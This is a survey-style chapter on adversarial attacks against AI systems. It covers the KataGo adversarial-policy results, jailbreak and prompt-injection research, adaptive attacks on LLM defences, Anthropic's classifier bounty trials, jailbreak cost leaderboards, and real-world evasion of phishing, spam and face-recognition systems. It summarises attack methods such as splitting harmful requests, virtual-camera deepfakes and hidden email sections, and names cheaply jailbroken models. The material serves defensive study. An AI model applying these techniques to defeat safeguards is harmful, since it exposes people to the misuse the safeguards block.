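In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Someone attacking a Go program may make any legal move, and only the result counts. There is no original picture to stay close to, so an Lp budget has no meaning.

Go also gives the defender unusual advantages, so if skill brings robustness in any domain, it should in Go. The best programs play far better than any human. They learned by playing opponents that were trying to win, so resisting an attacker is part of the task they trained for, and robustness has no built-in trade-off with ordinary accuracy.

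### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program then looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal parameters or compute gradients. KataGo did not change during the attack, which made it a fixed defender. The researchers trained their own player, the adversary, as follows:

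1. Start with a random network that knows nothing about Go.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
5. Once it wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search more.

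The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a worse fault.

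The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often does not fall until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits per move, when a single move can take over an hour, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

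Human amateurs beat this adversary, so it won by exploiting one weakness of one opponent rather than by being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the weakness by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Others have since used the ring trap against several other leading programs. Finding the trap took more than 2,200 days of processor time, but a good player can reuse it with little effort.

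### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, using about half as much computation as before. The retrained adversary still used a ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

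In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two new defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

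| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
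| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped a newly trained attacker, though the nine rounds made attacks harder when the defender had time to search. After each round, the defender beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker found a slightly different ring. The rings look much alike to a person, and a novice who knows the trick can avoid all of them, but training against one ring did not reliably help the program against the next.

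The transformer's failure rules out KataGo's type of network as the cause of the fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against copies of itself may never face some strategies because neither side tries them.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because they needed only a fraction of the computation used to train their targets (less than 5% for the separately trained attacker in the table). But most of the defender's computation had gone into learning to play Go. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. A defender who sees an attack can therefore repair that fault with relatively little computation, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks, or a defence that updates during play, might eventually work. However, they could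 not repair the whole class of faults before the next attacker arrived.

These results are strong evidence against the hope that AI systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable. KataGo was far above human level and still made blunders that a beginner could avoid. The results are weaker evidence that every capable system will lose to an attacker. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their attacker could practise against a copy of the target as often as it liked. KataGo also can't refuse to continue a suspicious game or ask a person to check the position, as many deployed systems can.

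### Why language models have no natural bound

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text in response to text. A "jailbreak" is an input that gets it to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a "prompt injection", the attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model will process while doing a task for someone else.

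The right label for a picture depends on what it shows, so image researchers limited the changes an attacker could make to keep the original label correct. As Rando and colleagues explain, jailbreaks don't need such a limit, because the developer never wants the model to give weapon instructions, whatever the input. An attack can therefore be any text of any length, and there is no original input to compare it with. Attackers who can download the model can also retrain it, and they don't need to preserve its other abilities as long as it answers their question.

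Rando and colleagues argue that this makes the new problems worse than the old ones in three ways:

- **They are harder to define.** A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition. A model that repeats harmful text the user has just supplied has technically produced it, but has revealed nothing.
- **They are harder to solve.** An attack program can adjust pixel values smoothly, but it has to swap whole words or parts of words, so gradients are much less useful. Defenders then can't generate strong attacks to train against. Nor can they prove much about a property that they can't state formally.
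- **They are harder to evaluate.** Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. If the defence is a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly by making the same mistakes. Companies also change their models without notice, so others can't repeat a test.

They conclude from this that there is "little hope" for broader and vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on well-defined ones. After a decade of work, the field has not solved the small-perturbation problem, even though it had a clear goal, a clear limit and a strong automatic attack.

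### Does the pessimistic inference hold?

Rando and colleagues list four opposing views. One is that research looks less tidy because it has finally turned from toy problems to real security. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, since the defender only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every answer right. They reply to the second view that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

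Some think that layers of safeguards could make failure rare enough, even if no single layer is secure. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Some also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues largely agree for average attacks, but say that security against the worst attack has barely improved.

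Their inference is sound for inputs, because an attacker who may send any text may also send a slightly altered one, so the broad problem includes the narrow one. But the two problems differ in what they require of outputs. The image benchmark requires a label for every picture and counts each error as a failure. A language model may refuse, and another program can check its answer before the user sees it. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work on abstention, permission to decline some inputs made a guarantee possible where none had been.

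Progress on the narrow problem also does not always have to come first. In Kaufmann and colleagues' image tests, some networks with no Lp robustness resisted unforeseen attacks better than an Lp-trained one. The inference is therefore most convincing as a warning about proof and measurement. Without a formal problem, researchers will struggle to show that a defence is secure, but the defence may still make attacks much harder.

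### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Published defences for language models have done badly when someone has tried hard to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences of four types: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

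The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection, but 96% of adaptive attacks in the same simulated setting. The same thing happened in Go, where a little training enabled a program to stop a known attacker but not a retrained one.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the humans collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. With images, by contrast, simple programs such as PGD find attacks far better than people can. The human advantage with language models may not last, because in February 2026 the UK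 AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated method that produces jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results refute the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers, but a defence that fails their test could still stop attackers with less time, money or information. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about filters, which they call useful but limited.

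### Guarding a few subjects

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to make them harder to attack on a narrow set of subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate models check what the user sends and what Claude writes. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. If the output checker detects harmful content, it stops the answer partway through.

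The system aims to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. The reasoning is that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with many steps to make a weapon, so one lucky answer isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps aren't independent, because the same jailbreak works on all of them.

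To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

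A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so its result has the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in other evaluations.

In a more demanding public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model, according to Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the trial tested a fixed defense. Participants also had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would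 have to find out by trying to follow the instructions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for the causes of such breaches and rebuilt the system. The old output checker received Claude's answer without the question, so it could miss harmful answers that made sense only in context. The new one checks both together. To save computation, the final version first screens every conversation with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers Claude has already computed while writing. Only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes on to a larger classifier.

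Paid attackers tested each version. In the table, a breach is serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Extra computation, relative to old system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, retuned | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Checker reads question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
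| Small checker, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large checker | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. The previous version had also withstood the paid programme without one, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

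Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had worked on the old system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Both attacks succeed by the usual definition, since the model answers, but a non-expert couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

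This protection degrades service for ordinary users far less than adversarial training does. In Bunzel's comparison, robust image classifiers lost more than seven percentage points of accuracy, while the final version of Anthropic's system refuses one request in 2,000. The difference arises largely because Anthropic's classifiers guard only a few subjects that most people never ask about, though they put no limit on what an attacker may send. However, Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

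### Buying robustness with more computation

Another proposal is to let reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, write more of them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacker's success rate fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions in which extra reasoning didn't help.

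Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller models that anyone can download, but they also found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps. A longer chain of reasoning is more likely to contain forbidden material, even if the final answer is a refusal. The benefit therefore depends on the developer keeping the reasoning private, which is impossible if attackers run the model themselves.

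*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking time helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain this. It proposes that a model can use the time to follow its safety instructions only if the attacked input resembles something in its training. Light training on attacked data should therefore make extra thinking time help more.

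KataGo's search is the same kind of remedy, with the same kind of limit. Increasing it from 4,096 to ten million visits, more than 2,000 times as much computation, only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. Search helped much more after the nine rounds of training, when increasing it from 512 to 4,096 visits reduced one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%.

Greater general ability seems to do little to protect models against jailbreaks without engineering work on safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering investment.

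### Fewer successes, dearer successes and no successes

An average-case measure gives the share of attacks that succeed. A system is secure in the worst case only if no attack succeeds. A measure between these two is the effort needed to find a successful attack, which is often what a real attacker cares about.

Attacks on some systems now take much longer to find. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. Davies reports that the time also varied by subject, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

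An update to a model can undo earlier gains in robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks, in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Two other kinds of attack were much more successful. Their average success rate fell from 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against a minor update, Fable 5.1. Part of the rise occurred because Fable 5.1 responded to more of a matched set of adversarial prompts (76.4%, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5). But this didn't explain the rise from 0.42% to 7.63% for the kind of attack that needed the fewest resources.

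In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff had worked on the Go attacks, compared models from four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 that experts had assembled from the same parts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
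|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a lower limit because the testers never found a universal jailbreak for those two models. Finding none in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 combinations might still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which defeated most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. The zeros are therefore evidence of good resistance to well-known attacks, but they don't establish worst-case security.

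The gap between models is more than a hundredfold, and the best-defended ones use methods their makers have described publicly. But strong safeguards on one model don't stop an attacker who can get the same help from another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cheapest jailbreak at $24, which gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks.

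## Field evidence: how attackers have beaten deployed systems

An attacker who can get what they want for $24 has little reason to spend $14,000. Most recorded attacks on deployed machine-learning systems used cheap methods. But the records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they are stronger evidence that cheap methods work than that expensive ones go unused.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts don't prove much, because keyword searches can easily miss incidents described in other words. The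 researchers then examined a security company's logs.

### What phishers do to a phishing detector

The unnamed company runs a detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Several image classifiers check a screenshot of each page for things such as a known logo or a login form, and the system combines their results into a score. If the score is clear, the system blocks or allows the page automatically. Otherwise, it sends the page to a human analyst.

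In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, it was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. The table shows which tricks the phishers used on the 100 pages, some of which had more than one.

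| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

For decades, phishers have used tricks like blurring and cropping to confuse software that reads text in images. None of these tricks requires knowledge of the classifier, and most would far exceed an Lp budget. A detector with excellent Lp robustness could still fail when the logo it is meant to match is missing.

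However, the sample has a serious gap because the researchers looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. The most successful attacks make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen those pages. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use crude tricks, but weak evidence that they use nothing else.

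Fooling the image classifiers also didn't always get a phishing page past the detector. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI, the phishers evaded the model that compares pages by appearance, but the detector's other components still caught the pages.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar tricks in a much larger collection, 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, they tested detectors that compare pages by appearance. The detectors did markedly worse on these pages than on the tidier datasets in the papers that introduced them. The researchers also examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some phishers had exploited weaknesses in how the detectors process a page, for instance by removing the login form. Others had removed the logo,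 or changed "facebook" to capitals in a different font.

Ji and colleagues then used white-box attacks to make their own adversarial logos with small perturbations. These also fooled logo-based detectors, and attacks made on one detector often worked on others. These detectors therefore have the weakness that laboratory researchers study, but phishers can evade them without exploiting it. The collection of phishing pages is also incomplete, because it contains only reported pages that were still online when the researchers' program visited. The program reached 6.1 million of 15.7 million reported addresses.

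Phishers have also begun to automate their tricks. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, part of the security vendor's catalogue of phishing techniques, describes ready-made kits that vary a page's layout, logos and colours almost without limit. One of the changes is a colour shift too slight for people to notice. That is a small perturbation in the laboratory sense, though the kits generate variations without calculating which would do the most harm. The catalogue gives examples but no figures for how often this works.

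### Classifiers with other defences around them

Facebook's defence against spam shows how little of an attack may involve a classifier that inspects content. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers, using the example of a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link:

1. **Automation.** Is a program doing the posting? This layer also stops attackers who send many test inputs in a short time.
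2. **Access.** Did the account get its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake or stolen?
3. **Activity.** Does the account post faster than ordinary users, or connect to other people in unusual ways?
4. **Application.** Does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The others are mostly general security measures, some of which need no machine learning. The layers also share information. For example, if an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook may limit how often it can post.

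A spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped a post. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle or wait to see what happens next, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to run the kind of black-box attack that learns from each answer. (Researchers have tested defences that look for such probing directly.)

Someone who posts by hand, slowly, from a genuine account can look like an ordinary user to the first three layers. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this because a single spam post earns very little and few spammers would make the effort. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to publish one abusive picture of one person. Their description also reflects the company's perspective and gives no figures for how much spam gets through, so it is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

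Spammers can also exploit software around the classifier. *Attacks against machine learning* describes a spammer who noticed that when an email contained the same attachment section several times, Gmail displayed only the last. The spammer added a hidden section full of links to reputable websites, so the reader saw only the advertisement while the filter also processed the links. Because the hidden section changed nothing the reader saw, a limit on visible change would not have excluded this attack.

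An attacker may succeed even when the model is right. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a research attack that used flat "phantom" figures to make real self-driving cars stop. The cars correctly recognised a human shape and stopped, as their makers' policy required.

### Evasion contests

In the 2021 MLSEC contest, contestants tried to get phishing pages past seven machine-learning detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers chose web pages partly because they are easier to modify than malware. Contestants were given ten phishing pages and had to alter each page's code without changing how the page looked. A page evaded a detector if its phishing score fell below 0.1. A perfect result was 70 evasions, with all ten pages evading all seven detectors. Ties went to the team that had sent the fewest queries.

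Four teams got all 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the contest's records and compared the teams.

| Place | Queries | Day of last entry | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers changed the code using their knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | 41 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | 12 | One person, also relying on knowledge of web pages |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

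Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, but query counts leave out most of what these attacks required. The winners used the fewest queries, fewer than five full rounds of scoring ten pages on seven detectors (70 queries per round). But they entered last, after watching the leaderboard, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and had finished a month earlier. The fourth team used 31 times as many queries as the winners but probably much less human effort.

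The contest shows that experts can beat such detectors with few queries and no access to the models' internals. It is weaker evidence that real attackers would prefer to work this way, because the rules rewarded using few queries. The winners reported that they first considered building a copy of the detectors to practise on, but dropped the idea because the many queries it takes would have counted against them in the rankings. The contest also returned an exact score for every page, whereas a phisher facing the commercial detector has to buy the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it is blocklisted.

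An earlier MLSEC contest, in 2020, used Windows malware and let other teams build the detectors. The winning defence combined known malware signatures, a learned classifier and a layer meant to catch attackers testing variations. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants sent. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past it and every other detector, mainly by hiding each program inside another.

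### Crimes, demonstrations and exercises

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of attacks on AI systems. The cases differ in their attack surface (the points at which an attacker can act on a system) and in who carried them out. Some were crimes, some were research demonstrations, and others were red-team exercises, in which a friendly team plays the attacker.

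| Target | Attack surface | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | A misconfigured web service | Discovery by security researchers |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | Information that the filter added to emails | Research demonstration |
| A Kaspersky malware detector | The features of malware files | Research demonstration by the company's own staff |
| A Chinese local tax system | The camera feed for face recognition | Crime |

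In the Clearview case, a misconfigured service let outsiders reach the company's code and training data without having to fool the recognition model. A later attacker could have used that material to design a white-box attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) concludes that a robust model would have been only a second line of defence here, after basic computer security.

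Proofpoint's filter left clues in the emails it processed about how it classified them. Researchers used these clues to train a copy of the filter, which they could study to find out what would get a message through. The Kaspersky team used a similar method on malware. They knew how the detector turned files into features but not the model's internals, so they used gradients from a substitute model to alter their malware to fool the substitute. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector. Skilled people can therefore use laboratory methods against commercial products, although the attackers in both cases were researchers, not criminals.

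AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that two people gained access to a Chinese local government's tax system by defeating its face-recognition check. They set up a shell company and, starting in 2018, sent false invoices through the system, collecting $77 million. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, they used an app that acts as a virtual camera to feed the check generated video instead of a live picture. Training the recognition model to ignore small pixel changes would not have stopped this, because the video showed the victim's face. The system needed a way to verify that the picture came from a real camera.

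AVID files this crime under "Adversarial Example". That fits the broad definition of the term, but someone counting such entries would misjudge how often criminals use the methods in the research literature.

The attack still works on some systems. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, December 2025) describes a new ATLAS case in which a red team from iProov, which sells face verification, used face-swap software and a virtual camera to get through identity checks of the kind that banks use for new customers, but only in a test environment. A MITRE red team has also attacked a commercial face-identification service, combining ordinary intrusion, such as finding valid accounts, with an adversarial attack in front of the camera (PromptRiskDB, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*).

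Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that their sources had presented as real or practical, most of them from ATLAS. They found that robust training was most useful when the attacker could study the model closely, either because data had been stolen or because the company had to put the model on customers' computers. In their example of the second case, researchers took apart the home version of Cylance, an antivirus product, found text that it treated as a sign of harmless software, and added that text to malware, which Cylance then let through. Even here the change wasn't small. Like the code that Pierazzi and colleagues copied from harmless apps, the added text could be as long as the attacker liked.

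### How much access outsiders have

ATLAS shows that certain attacks are possible, but not how many companies are exposed to them. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). They asked what an outsider could do, such as see the model, send it inputs or read its outputs.

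Only 4.1% of participants described a system open to white-box evasion, but 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. Almost half (48.1%) said outsiders couldn't query their model.

The systems that accepted queries tended to have either a low limit or none. About 16% of participants reported a limit below 100 queries, another 16% reported no limit, and only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A limit of 100 would stop those eight attacks, but it might not stop an expert, since the MLSEC winners needed an average of 32 queries per page to get past all seven detectors.

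The 4.1% figure may also understate how feasible white-box attacks are. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) further trained someone else's model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can develop an attack on it that may also work on the further-trained version, though such transfer is unreliable. Raff and colleagues cite tests under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge.

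Grosse and colleagues recruited mainly through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners. Their participants were mostly in Europe and North America, and 70 of them left some questions unanswered. People who run a system may not know all the ways into it, so the true exposure could be higher. Participants who knew more about AI security didn't report tighter access than others, so the restrictions seem to come more from how companies use their models than from any plan to stop adversarial attacks.

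Earlier surveys found little concern about such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several, including a 2020 survey of 28 companies. Most of the companies didn't know how to answer questions about adversarial machine learning, and the companies worried more about attackers tampering with training data. In 2022, another team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

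### Microsoft's red team

A Microsoft team attacks the company's own AI products before outsiders can. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) lists eight lessons from this work. The second is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", because simple methods often work as well and an attacker can target the whole system. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that the lessons came from 80 operations since 2021. Of the products, 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, which are AI assistants built into other software.

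The same team's 2024 BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, put ordinary security failures, such as login credentials in a copilot's source code, ahead of prompt injection. The team also used a jailbreak to run code through a tool that executes programs for the user. The harm from that jailbreak depended on what the surrounding software let the model do.

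Hyrum Anderson had drawn a similar lesson from Microsoft's earlier, non-generative systems. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), he reported that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for systems that use machine learning.

These were exercises, so they show what a skilled team could do rather than what criminals did. The published lessons don't include a comparison of simple and gradient-based attacks on the same products, which would best test the second lesson. The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Anderson is also an author of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

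More recent evidence of real attacks supports the same conclusion but is limited. *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk by Liaghati (September 2025), presented recent malicious attacks on the computer systems that host AI rather than on the models themselves. The examples were selected for the talk, with no count of how common each kind of attack is.

### The argument from cost

Apruzzese and colleagues give an economic explanation for the pattern. Attackers will choose the cheapest method that achieves their goal, and companies will defend first against the attacks they expect most. Whether anyone would use a laboratory attack therefore depends on how its cost compares with that of alternatives such as blurring a logo.

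Research papers rarely report how much money an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these 88, 63% used images in their experiments, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% tested a real system. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money. One used light projectors, some of which cost a few hundred dollars, and the other two needed a few dollars in query fees. None of the three included the value of the attacker's time.

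In July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, had a public exchange with Battista Biggio, a researcher who has studied such attacks for many years. Berlin argued that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing recognisable in common. If someone used a published attack on a large scale, Berlin expected Sophos to block it within hours, in a way that would force the attacker to rewrite the tool. Biggio replied that defences are still useful if they increase the effort an attack requires, and that tests can expose weaknesses even in complex systems. He agreed, however, that Lp norms are "not that useful here".

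Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were talking about different attackers. Berlin meant criminals who attack thousands of targets, whom a defender can study and block. Many research papers describe someone who attacks rarely and carefully. Facebook and Sophos can respond to the first kind within hours or days, so attackers who beat the current model may not succeed for long, but the second kind may get what they want before anyone responds.

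In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini also asks whether researchers have any attacks on real systems with realistic threat models. For malware, Carlini notes that a real attacker, unlike one in the laboratory, gets almost no queries, doesn't know the features or the model, and has no use for an Lp limit. Of the three examples, Carlini marks only ad blocking as meeting every condition.

A flaw can be harmful even if attackers don't compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best. This would be a less efficient version of the search a gradient attack performs, and it could find some of the same flaws. Some phishing kits already do part of this by varying a page's colours automatically.

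If attackers choose crude methods because they are easy, they will change methods when the crude ones stop working. If companies learned to recognise blurred and missing logos, phishers would have more reason to try something harder. Harder methods may also come to take less effort, particularly if AI agents, which broke into several companies' systems in 2026, can do the skilled work. Companies therefore have good reason to start by fixing the weaknesses that today's crude attacks exploit, but those attacks are a poor basis for predicting how well a company's model would resist attack after the fixes.

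### Attacks that leave no record

In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their paper explains that an analyst who finds an evasive page usually can't tell whether its maker used an algorithm or a good guess, and would have to ask the maker to be certain. Attacks that nobody detects don't reach the analyst at all.

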